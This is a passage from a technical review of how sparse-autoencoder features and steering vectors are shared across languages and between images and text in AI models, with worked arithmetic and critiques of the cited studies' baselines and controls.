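If a dictionary has 8,192 features and each sentence activates 128 of them, two random sets of 128 would share about two features (128 × 128 / 8,192), for a Jaccard index of 2/254, or 0.008.

Like neurons, however, real features differ greatly in how often they fire. If feature i fires on a share pᵢ of English sentences and a share qᵢ of French ones, two unrelated sentences have on average

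Σ pᵢqᵢ

features in common. A feature that fires on one sentence in 64 in both languages adds about 0.0002 to this sum. One that fires on every sentence adds 1.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the overlap between the features active on English sentences and those active on unrelated Russian sentences in Gemma-3-27B. The average Jaccard index was 0.13. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer, and a text activated about 22 of them at layer 31, so random sets of that size would have scored less than 0.001.

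Five features that fire on every sentence could explain the difference. Two sets of 22 features that share only those five have a Jaccard index of 5/39, or 0.13. Karne recorded the features at each text's last token, which is usually a full stop in both languages, so features for full stops or the ends of sentences are likely candidates. Whatever these features are, an overlap of 0.13 in this study is no evidence of shared meaning, even though it is nearly 200 times the score for random sets.

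### One language in two scripts

Karne's main comparisons use Serbian because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The study can therefore change only the script. It took 300 FLORES sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. The table gives the Jaccard index averaged over all 62 layers.

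| Texts compared | What differs | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

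The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. For two sets of 22 features, an index of 0.39 corresponds to about 12 shared features, and 0.57 to about 16. If five of the 12 fire on everything, only the other seven are evidence of shared content. Excluding those five would lower the index from 0.39 to about 0.26, but it would also lower the baseline to about zero.

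English paraphrases reach only 0.63, so that is a more realistic upper limit than 1. The Russian paraphrases are about halfway between unrelated text and an English paraphrase. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma models, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a different kind of dictionary.

As with CKA, a shared topic alone could raise the score. The sentences come from news, educational texts and travel guides, so a feature for travel advice would fire on an English sentence about visiting a temple and on its Russian paraphrase, but not on an unrelated Russian sentence about an election.

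### Labels that hold in some scripts only

A feature that fires in two languages may not fire in a third. This matters because researchers usually rely on short labels, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate each feature most. Karne selected features that had labels describing content and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

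| Version of the sentence | Failures at layer 16 | Failures at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

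The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of how the features were selected, since every feature had already fired on closely related English and Russian text. The selection does not explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. At layer 53, the features failed 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin, although the words were identical.

Karne suggests that the features work less well on forms that are rare in the model's training data. Serbian accounts for less than 0.3% of the pages in a large web archive, and most Serbian text online is in Latin script. The cause could be the model, which may represent Serbian Cyrillic less clearly, or the dictionary, whose thresholds may suit the text that was most common in its own training data. A feature's failure to fire also doesn't prove that the meaning is lost, because a more general feature may fire instead.

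### Overlap across whole paragraphs

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared paragraphs instead of single tokens. The researchers had Claude translate English paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, then recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each paragraph. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the outputs of feed-forward layers. For each layer and pair of languages, the researchers compared the Jaccard index for translations with the index for unrelated paragraphs.

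Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model. Each model has its own dictionary, so some of this difference could come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

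Such overlap does not seem to require a large share of English in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied that share and found shared representations even in models with no dominant language.

Features that fire in several languages don't necessarily influence the answer in all of them. In the example about the opposite of "small", Anthropic's researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 fired in English, French and Chinese, but only 10 were influential in all three.

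Counting every feature that fires anywhere in a text also makes the score depend on text length. Suppose each feature fires at random on 1% of tokens. In a text of 20 tokens, a feature has an 18% chance of firing at least once, and two unrelated texts of that length have a Jaccard index of about 0.10. With 200 tokens, the chance rises to 87% and the index to about 0.76.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic, found that overlap between translations increases with length. To test whether accidental activations were responsible, they compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. The last sentences shared more features than the first when the paragraphs were translations, and fewer when they were unrelated. Accidental activations should affect first and last sentences equally, so they conclude that the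 model's representation of the content becomes richer as context accumulates. The test supports this, but it doesn't measure how much of the increase over whole paragraphs comes from richer context and how much from the larger number of tokens.

### Early layers: shared or not?

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* seems to contradict Anthropic's result. It found that in Gemma 2 2B, tested in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, shared features dominate the early layers, while the middle layers contain both shared and language-specific features. Andrylie and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, where features common to at least nine of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and features specific to one language in the middle and late layers. They also saw this trend in Gemma 2.

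The results may differ because the studies count different things. Andrylie and colleagues count how many languages each frequent feature fires in. A feature for commas fires in many languages, so it counts as shared. But it fires on unrelated paragraphs as readily as on translations, so it does not raise the overlap of translations above Anthropic's baseline. An early layer could therefore contain many shared features and still represent little of a sentence's meaning the same way across languages.

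### English and multilingual dictionaries

The texts used to train a dictionary also affect which features it contains. A dictionary trained only on English is unlikely to include features for things that occur only in other languages. French text may then activate English features because the dictionary has no better match, which raises the overlap, or activate very few features, which lowers it.

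*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tested how training data affects dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It compared pairs of dictionaries with the same design and number of training steps, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in 21 languages. It used each dictionary to steer translations into a chosen language, then measured how often the output was in that language and scored translation quality with COMET, an automatic metric. The table compares the dictionaries at some of the layers where steering worked best.

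| Model and layer | Correct language, 21 languages | Correct language, English only | COMET, 21 languages | COMET, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |

The results are less clear than the paper's conclusion that multilingual training consistently strengthens cross-lingual representations. The differences in Gemma are small. In Llama, the multilingual dictionary produced better translations, but they were less often in the right language. The researchers also trained each dictionary on only about 123 million of the 2.1 billion tokens they had selected, which is about six million per language for the multilingual one. Longer training might produce a larger difference. Steering is also only an indirect test of whether features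 overlap.

The same paper has more direct evidence that the choice of dictionary matters. For each language, the researchers took the average strength of every feature and subtracted its average in the other languages. They correlated the resulting vectors between languages and measured how distinct the languages are by the share of the pattern that a single common component did not explain. At every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the languages looked less distinct in the published Llama Scope dictionaries than in the residual stream. The paper suggests that English-heavy training data and the design of the dictionaries both contributed, though it did not test them separately.

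### Size, seed, threshold and tokens

A larger dictionary can make the same activations look less shared across languages. Suppose the French activation for "earthquake" is e + g, where e stands for earthquakes and g for French, and the two vectors are perpendicular with length 1. A dictionary can represent this activation with an earthquake feature and a French feature, each at strength 1, and the earthquake feature will also fire in English. It can also use a single feature for earthquakes in French, with strength √2. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature has a lower sparsity penalty, 1.41 instead of 2.

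A dictionary needs more entries if each feature combines a concept with a language. For 1,000 concepts in ten languages, combined features take 10,000 entries, while separate features for concepts and languages take 1,010. A small dictionary therefore favours shared features, which a larger one has room to split by language. The random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights, can also affect which solution training reaches for a given concept. Karne varied the size and sparsity of the dictionaries for Gemma-3-27B and found the same overall pattern, so these two choices don't always change the conclusion.

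The activation threshold turns small differences in strength into complete misses. If a feature's threshold is 1, it counts as shared when its strength is 1.1 in both English and French, but not when the French value is 0.9. Karne found that active features were usually well above their thresholds, with a median strength of 1.67 times the threshold and only 11.6% within 10% of it. However, this check covers only the features that fired, so it can't show how many of the Serbian failures were just below the threshold.

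Languages also differ in how many tokens they need for the same sentence. The sentences in the Serbian study average 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic, so counting every feature that fires anywhere in a sentence gives the Cyrillic version more chances to activate features. Karne avoided this by using only the last token. The difference in token counts between the two Serbian scripts then explained only about 3% of the variation in their overlap. Averaging over all tokens kept the comparisons in the same order but separated them less clearly from the baselines. Tokenization can affect the representation itself, too. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* attributes Gemma 2 2B's poor results on an Arabic sentence-completion test to fragmented words and sparse feature activation.

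### Making the count more credible

A co-activation score depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so the most useful check is to repeat the measurement with another dictionary. Comparing two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed shows how much the score varies by chance. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes, or ones trained on different languages, shows whether the result depends on how the features divide up the activations.

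Researchers should also report the reconstruction error for each language. If a dictionary recovers 90% of the English activations but only 60% of the Swahili ones, a low overlap may be due to poor reconstruction rather than a difference in the model. A baseline of unrelated texts should use the same counting method and texts of similar length and topic. Removing features that fire on most unrelated texts then shows whether the remaining overlap depends on content.

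None of these checks shows that the model uses the shared features. To test that, researchers have to change the features and observe the effect, as Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. When they removed only the multilingual features for grammatical concepts, the accuracy of classifiers for those concepts fell to nearly chance across languages.

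## Dictionary features across images and text

A sparse autoencoder trained on both images and captions often learns two features for one concept, one that fires on photographs and one that fires on text. The model may represent the concept differently in the two modalities, or the autoencoder may have split a representation that the model shares between them. Most of the evidence comes from autoencoders trained on the output embeddings of CLIP and similar models rather than on their hidden layers.

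### Why captions are harder than translations

Because of the modality gap, image and caption embeddings lie in different regions, and a dictionary has to reconstruct this displacement along with the content. Suppose every image embedding contains the vector 3o, every caption embedding contains −3o, and a concept adds e to both, where o and e are perpendicular unit vectors. The displacement then makes up nine-tenths of each embedding's squared length. A dictionary with a low reconstruction error needs features for the displacement, and these will fire in only one modality, whatever the image or caption is about.

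*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such features in six models. In one dictionary, the strongest text-only features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 and never fired on the same input. Half of the inputs were captions, and these features between them fired on about 46% of all inputs. They are therefore nearly copies of a single offset that almost every caption has.

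A feature's energy, meaning its average squared strength, can also differ between modalities because captions, unlike translations, omit much of what they describe. If 40% of photographs contain grass but only 4% of captions mention it, a feature that responds equally strongly to pictures of grass and to the word will have ten times as much energy in images as in text.

### Modality scores and bridge scores

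Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, introduced two scores for features like these. The modality score of feature i is

sᵢ = E[zᵢ(image)] / (E[zᵢ(image)] + E[zᵢ(caption)]),

where zᵢ is the feature's strength and E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means that the feature fires only on images, 0 means only on captions, and 0.5 means equal use. Dhimoïla and colleagues square the strengths before averaging, which pushes unequal features towards the extremes. A feature with strength 3 on every image and 1 on every caption scores 0.75 without squaring and 0.90 with it.

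The modality score doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which image. A feature that fires on photographs of dogs and on captions about cars could score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a feature represents a shared concept. An extreme score doesn't rule one out either, since the grass feature scores 0.91 despite having one meaning.

The bridge score uses the pairing. For features i and j with directions dᵢ and dⱼ, it is

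Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) zⱼ(caption)] × (dᵢ·dⱼ),

where the average now runs over matching pairs. The first factor is high when feature i is strong on an image and feature j is strong on its caption. The second is the cosine similarity of their directions. If we add up the scores for all pairs of features, we get the average dot product between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption, so each score is one pair's contribution to the match.

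However, some of that contribution may be unrelated to content. Suppose an image feature and a text feature fire at strength 1 on every input, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Their bridge score is 0.1. Two surfboard features that fire together on 1% of pairs, at strength 1 and with a cosine similarity of 0.6, score 0.006. Shuffling the captions leaves the first score at 0.1 but cuts the second to 0.00006. Subtracting the shuffled scores would reduce the always-active pair's score to zero and keep almost all of the surfboard pair's score.

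Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on embeddings from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. In every model, the features' modality scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5, though the paper shows this only in histograms and gives no percentage. When they weighted features by average strength, almost all the weight was at the extremes. Features for the modality offset could produce much of the weighted result, because they are strong and fire constantly.

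Bridge scores linked many of the single-modality features across images and text. For example, they linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. Many features also fired almost exclusively in one modality, even though their directions barely distinguished images from captions when the researchers used them as classifiers.

The researchers attribute this mismatch to the step that makes the strengths sparse. As with translations, a feature that is only slightly weaker in one modality can fall below the cut-off every time in that modality, which gives it a modality score of 0 or 1.

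### Different directions for the same concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, call this separation the modality split: one concept activates different dictionary entries in images and in text. They argue that its main cause is in the model, which encodes the concept along a different direction in each modality. In their account, the embeddings of an image and its caption are

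x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and y = Σ zᵢψᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i in both, φᵢ is its image direction and ψᵢ is its text direction. Earlier work had assumed that φᵢ and ψᵢ are the same.

To test this assumption, they trained one dictionary on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings, so that images and text did not compete for entries. They compared each image feature with each text feature by computing the correlation between their strengths across matching images and captions, and took a high correlation as a sign that the two features represent the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the features' directions.

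In CLIP, image feature 1789 and text feature 1654 both responded to baseball. Their activation strengths had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. For a pair of features that responded to policemen, the distance was 0.50. Results were similar across four models on MSCOCO. More strongly correlated pairs tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 typically had different directions.

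The random seed used in training could also separate two features. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this effect on SigLIP 2 with five seeds and 4,096 features. After they matched the features between dictionaries as well as possible, the average cosine similarity was 0.16, but it was 0.92 among the 512 features with the most energy, which accounted for about 99% of the total energy. If CLIP behaves similarly, a distance of 0.42 is much larger than seed noise would explain for a common concept, but not for a rare one.

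The two features may also not represent exactly the same thing. Photographs of baseball usually include grass that the captions don't mention. If an image feature combined baseball and grass in equal parts, it would be 0.29 away from a text feature for baseball alone, even if the model represented baseball identically in both modalities. The two features could still be highly correlated.

The same problem affects the paper's proof that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If an image shows baseball and grass but its caption mentions only baseball, their embeddings will differ even when every concept has a single direction.

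### How dictionary size changes the answer

Lee and colleagues then asked what a single dictionary would learn if each concept had different image and text directions. Suppose there are n concepts, so rare that hardly any input contains more than one. The reconstruction error then depends on how well the dictionary can reproduce the 2n directions one at a time. In their simplified model, only the strongest feature fires on each input.

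With at least 2n entries, every direction can have its own, and the error from inputs with a single concept is zero. Putting the two baseball directions in one entry would not lower the reconstruction error. With fewer than 2n entries, some directions have to share. For two equally strong directions with cosine similarity ρ, the best shared entry lies halfway between them. It misses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length of each, so merging them adds 1 − ρ to the error in total, which is their cosine distance. For the baseball pair, ρ is 0.58, so a shared entry would miss 21% of each direction's squared length.

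The merge that adds the least error joins directions that are close together, whether or not they have the same meaning. In the invented example below, baseball and tennis each have an image direction and a text direction, and these are 0.42 apart for each sport. The distance between the two sports within a modality varies by column. Directions that differ in both sport and modality are more than 0.42 apart.

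| Entries in the dictionary | Multimodal features if the sports are 0.60 apart | Multimodal features if the sports are 0.30 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

When baseball and tennis are 0.60 apart, a small dictionary merges the image and text directions for each sport. When they are 0.30 apart, it merges the image directions for the two sports instead. In the first case, shrinking the dictionary raises the share of multimodal features from 0% to 100%, although the embeddings are the same.

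The percentages of multimodal features in two models are comparable only if both dictionaries have enough entries relative to the number of concepts, and nobody knows that number for a real model. Some entries also never fire after training, so the dictionary is effectively smaller than its entry count.

### Rewarding features that serve both modalities

Dhimoïla and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where the split comes from. They start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption, that a concept shared across modalities has the same average energy in each. To favour dictionaries that fit this assumption, they add an alignment penalty to the training objective:

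loss = reconstruction loss − β × (average cosine similarity between the feature strengths of an image and those of its caption).

They trained dictionaries with and without this term on a million embeddings from each of six models. They then divided the total bridge score of pairs that include a multimodal feature by the total for pairs with only single-modality features. This ratio, which they call ρ and I call R to avoid confusion with cosine similarity, is above 1 when multimodal features account for most of the match.

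In CLIP, R rose from 0.33 without the penalty to 4.23 with it. In the other five models it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, although the paper's text describes an increase of more than tenfold across models. Explained variance fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 in CLIP, and by less in the other models. The drop was small partly because the researchers chose the largest β that kept the loss of explained variance below 0.05.

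The researchers also removed the single-modality features and tested whether the remaining ones could still match images to captions. With the penalty, the share of correct first choices among 256 candidates fell by 0.125 in CLIP and by no more than 0.021 in the other models. This supports their claim that multimodal features sustain the matching. In SigLIP 2, however, R was only 1.48 with the penalty, so pairs of single-modality features still contributed about 40% of the total bridge score. That doesn't fit the stronger claim that multimodal features account for all of the matching.

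Their definition of "multimodal" is also broad. It covers modality scores from 0.05 to 0.95, so a feature that fires equally often in both modalities can be more than four times as strong in one and still qualify. They report that most scores lie close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters less.

Their best evidence that dictionaries can split a shared concept comes from artificial data with known directions. When each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, the feature strengths recovered by the ordinary dictionary had an average similarity of 0.29 to the true pattern, compared with 0.52 for the dictionary trained with the penalty. When the directions differed, the two dictionaries did about equally well (0.83 and 0.81), so the penalty did not seem to create false shared features.

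A stronger penalty can do so, however. Lee and colleagues analysed a similar penalty with weight λ for a single concept. Separate entries have no reconstruction error but earn no reward, because the image and the caption activate different features. A shared entry costs 1 − ρ in reconstruction and earns λ(1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is again the cosine similarity of the two directions. The dictionary therefore merges them once

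λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

For the baseball pair, the threshold is about 0.53, which isn't comparable with β because β applies to rescaled strengths. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that β had almost no effect below 0.0001. Above 0.001, they found features that fired on every input. These features raise the similarity between an image and its caption without representing anything about either.

Alternatively, Lee and colleagues train separate dictionaries and then renumber the text features to maximise their total correlation with the image features. Renumbering does not change the features' directions. They compare the methods on CLIP by using only the feature strengths to choose a caption for each MSCOCO image and to classify ImageNet images.

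| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with a group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The group-sparse penalty is lower when an image and its caption activate the same dictionary entry than when they activate two different ones. Separate dictionaries score about zero before matching because their entries are numbered arbitrarily. After matching, they do best at finding captions, which is good evidence that many image features have a text counterpart. The table is weaker evidence that the counterparts have different directions, since the shared dictionary's reconstruction error is only 0.001 higher.

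The poor result for the Iso-Energy penalty doesn't contradict the findings of Dhimoïla and colleagues. They matched reconstructed embeddings, in which two different features with similar directions still contribute to the match. Comparing feature strengths ignores this similarity in direction.

### The encoder can change the result

The method for choosing which features fire can also affect the modality scores. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the usual encoder with matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what remains.

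The earlier example with the offset 3o shows why this could matter. Suppose a feature's direction is 0.2o + 0.98e, which leans slightly towards images. Its dot product is 1.58 with an image embedding, 3o + e, and 0.38 with a caption embedding, −3o + e. With a threshold of 1, the feature fires only on images. Matching pursuit would first choose a feature for the offset and subtract it, leaving e in both cases and making both dot products 0.98.

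Costa and colleagues report that matching pursuit helps reveal structure that images and text share, but a comparison on CLIP by Dhimoïla and colleagues suggests otherwise. The table gives R for several encoders, with dictionaries that have 8 or 64 times as many entries as the embedding has dimensions.

| Encoder | 8 times, 20 active features | 64 times, 50 active features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
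| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the alignment penalty | 4.23 | 2.69 |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active features instead of the number on each input. In the smaller dictionaries, multimodal features appear to account for most of the match or less than half of it, depending only on the choice of encoder. Without the penalty, matching pursuit has the lowest ratio at both sizes. But each encoder had its own newly trained dictionary, so the comparison doesn't separate the direct effect of the rule for choosing features from its effect on what the dictionary learns.

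Without the penalty, R rises with dictionary size for four of the five encoders. But the number of active features per input also rose from 20 to 50, so weaker features can fire that would otherwise have missed the cut-off in one modality. The rise in R therefore may not be evidence against the prediction that larger dictionaries split concepts.

### Is the concept split, or only the dictionary?

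A direct test would estimate a concept's directions without a dictionary. For baseball, researchers could subtract the average embedding of photographs without baseball from the average of those with it, then do the same for captions. Each subtraction cancels the modality offset. The cosine similarity between the two differences would measure how closely the image and text directions agree. Computing the difference separately for two halves of the photographs, then comparing the results, would show how much agreement to expect from a single direction. If the halves agreed at 0.95 but photographs and captions only at 0.58, the model itself would represent baseball differently in images and text. If both figures were about 0.95, the dictionary would have introduced the split.

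The photographs with and without baseball would have to be similar in other respects, such as the amount of grass. Otherwise the test would repeat the problem of features that combine several things.

The reconstruction error for individual concepts would provide a second test. A shared entry should miss about 21% of each baseball direction if the two really are 0.42 apart, and should add no error if they are the same. The average error over all inputs can't distinguish these cases, because a concept that appears in 1% of photographs barely affects it.

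Varying the dictionary's size while keeping the encoder and the number of active features fixed would show how much of the reported split depends on size.

### Language models that take images

When a language model takes in image vectors directly, a shared feature could affect later computation in the same way for images and text. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for such features in LLaVA 1.5. They found some overlap between the features active on images and on text about the same concepts, and signs that visual features persist through the early layers of the language model. They describe the evidence as qualitative and preliminary, so it doesn't establish how common shared features are or how much the active features would overlap for unrelated images and text.

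Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) made the best-known claim of this kind. It described features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to both text and images, including one that fired on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in several languages. The researchers trained the dictionaries only on text, so separate image and text directions could not have been merged for lack of entries. The examples are therefore stronger evidence of shared representations than a multimodal feature from a small dictionary trained on both images and text would be. But the claim about images is also qualitative, because it rests on selected examples, which can't show what share of the features respond to both.

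## Steering that carries over to another language or modality

A feature may fire on both a photograph and its caption but affect the answer in only one case. Steering tests the effect directly. Researchers derive a direction, called a steering vector, from examples in one language, add it to the model's activations while the model works in another language, and check whether the output changes as intended.

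### The procedure

To test whether happiness has a common direction in languages A and B, researchers take four steps.

1. They collect pairs of inputs in language A that differ only in the property, such as "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad".
2. They record the activations at one layer and compute v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), where h⁺ comes from the happy inputs and h⁻ from the sad ones.
3. While the model processes language B, they replace the activation h at chosen positions with h + αv/‖v‖, where α is the strength.
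4. They compare the output with what the model produces when α is zero.

The subtraction in step 2 cancels the language offset, so adding an English vector to a French activation moves it within the French region rather than towards the English one.

The same steps work for images. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) generated a picture of a person, used an image editor to make the person look happy in one copy and sad in another, and averaged the activations over all image positions.

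### The transfer ratio and its controls

The size of the change in B means little by itself, so researchers compare it with what B's own vector achieves:

transfer = (effect of A's vector in B) / (effect of B's own vector in B).

If a French vector raises the share of cheerful French stories by 40 percentage points and an English vector raises it by 30, transfer is 30/40, or 0.75. Dividing by the French vector's effect accounts for outputs that are hard to steer with any vector. If the French vector raised the share by only 5 points, an English vector that raised it by 4 would be nearly as good. But a small denominator makes the ratio unstable, and a ratio above 1 often means that the target language's own vector is poor.

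Researchers should scale the two vectors to the same length before choosing a steering strength. In Emu3.5, one of the models Zeng and colleagues tested, text activations are about 19 times as long as image activations, so an unscaled text vector could overwhelm an image activation whatever the vector's direction.

Adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same positions, gives a baseline for the effect of any perturbation that size. If random vectors raise the share of cheerful stories by 10 points, subtracting this baseline reduces the English vector's effect from 30 points to 20 and the French vector's from 40 to 30, so transfer falls from 0.75 (30/40) to 0.67 (20/30).

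Even when the two vectors have equal length, the strength that works best for one may have no effect with the other or may ruin the output. Researchers therefore tune each strength separately, on prompts they don't use for the final comparison. The ratio then compares each vector's best result, so a transferred vector can score 1 even if it needs three times the strength of the other.

Strong steering can also make a model repeat "happy" until the text is useless, and a judge that scores only happiness would count this as a success. Scoring fluency separately prevents this, provided the vectors are compared only at strengths that keep fluency near normal.

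### Languages: English vectors and a lesson about controls

Schut and colleagues also steered models towards chosen topics. When the prompt and answer were in another language, vectors computed from English text still worked, and they worked better than vectors computed from text in that language, which corresponds to a transfer ratio above 1. They take this as evidence that the models make key decisions in a space close to English. The result could also arise because English, with far more training data, gives a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

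The controls matter more when the effects are small, as Kirtane and Huang (2026) show in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct six solved problems in English, followed by a question in another language. The questions came from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. For each of 12 languages, they computed the average difference between activations on text in that language and on parallel English text, and added this "language vector" to the prompt's activations. As controls, they repeated the test with the vectors of the nearest and farthest languages by cosine distance and with random vectors, all scaled to the length of the language's own vector.

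| Vector added | Accuracy | Gain over no steering | Share of own vector's gain | Share after subtracting the random gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.01% | | | |
| The language's own | 65.87% | 4.86 | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest language's | 63.59% | 2.58 | 53% | 34% |
| Random | 62.43% | 1.42 | 29% | 0% |
| Farthest language's | 62.10% | 1.09 | 22% | −10% |

Measured by raw gains, the nearest language's vector recovers just over half of the benefit, but a random vector recovers more than half of that amount. The farthest language's vector produces a gain of about one point, slightly less than the random vector does. Without the random control, that gain would have looked like weak transfer between distant languages.

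A random vector may help partly because of how Kirtane and Huang chose the settings. For each vector, they used separate validation questions to pick the best of 96 combinations of layer, strength and position, and left steering off if no combination helped. With so many options, even a random vector can end up with a setting where it does some good, or at least little harm.

Kirtane and Huang conclude that vectors from nearby languages yield higher accuracy than vectors from distant ones. The averages fit a steering effect that declines with distance between representations, but the evidence is thin. The published accuracies imply 84 test questions per language, so the nearest vectors beat the farthest by 15 questions out of 1,008, and German and Swahili account for 12 of those 15. In four languages the two vectors tied, and in three the farthest one did better. (The nearest vector to Swahili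 was the Catalan one, so distance between vectors is only loosely related to kinship between languages.)

Catalan and Galician show how noisy the results for single languages are. Their vectors are nearly identical, with a cosine distance of 0.027 when computed from FLORES sentences. Yet the Catalan vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64.29% to 71.43%, while the Galician vector had no effect in Catalan. Catalan's own vector raised accuracy there from 64.29% to 69.05%. Vectors this similar should have similar effects, so the difference is probably due to chance or the separately chosen settings.

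The benefit of a language's own vector is better established, averaging 5.29 points across three random seeds (95% confidence interval 3.04 to 7.77). But these vectors encode a text's language, not a concept such as happiness, so the study doesn't test whether a concept's direction in one language also works in another.

### Text vectors and questions about pictures

Many vision-language models start as text-only models. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, computed steering vectors in the original text-only models and added them to the vision-language models built from them. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added, at the image positions, a dictionary feature for "red" from its text-only predecessor. As they increased the feature's strength, the model's most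 likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

They also tried to improve accuracy on questions about where objects are in a picture. Their vector for spatial relations was the average activation on words that express such relations minus the average activation on other words in the same sentences. The table gives the accuracy on these questions.

| Model | No steering | Vector at text positions | Vector at image positions | Both |
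|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

The 7.3-point gain in PaliGemma2-3B comes from adding a text-derived vector at text positions, even though the question is about an image. Only the column for image positions shows whether the vector works in the other modality, and the effects there are +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3 points. The scores move in steps of about two-thirds of a point, which suggests the test has 150 questions, so a gain of 2.7 points would be four more correct answers.

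Higher accuracy is also hard to interpret. The spatial vector doesn't distinguish left from right, so it can't specify the answer. It may make the model give more weight to the spatial part of the question, which could raise accuracy even if text and images share no representation of position. The colour demonstration is closer to a test of shared directions because its vector does specify the answer. Neither test compares the text vector with one derived from images, so neither gives a transfer ratio.

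### Models that generate both text and images

Zeng and colleagues tested how well steering vectors transfer between text and images, in both directions, compared with native vectors taken from the modality being steered. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and images one token at a time with the same weights. They could therefore add a vector derived from sentences while a model generated an image, and a vector derived from images while it generated text.

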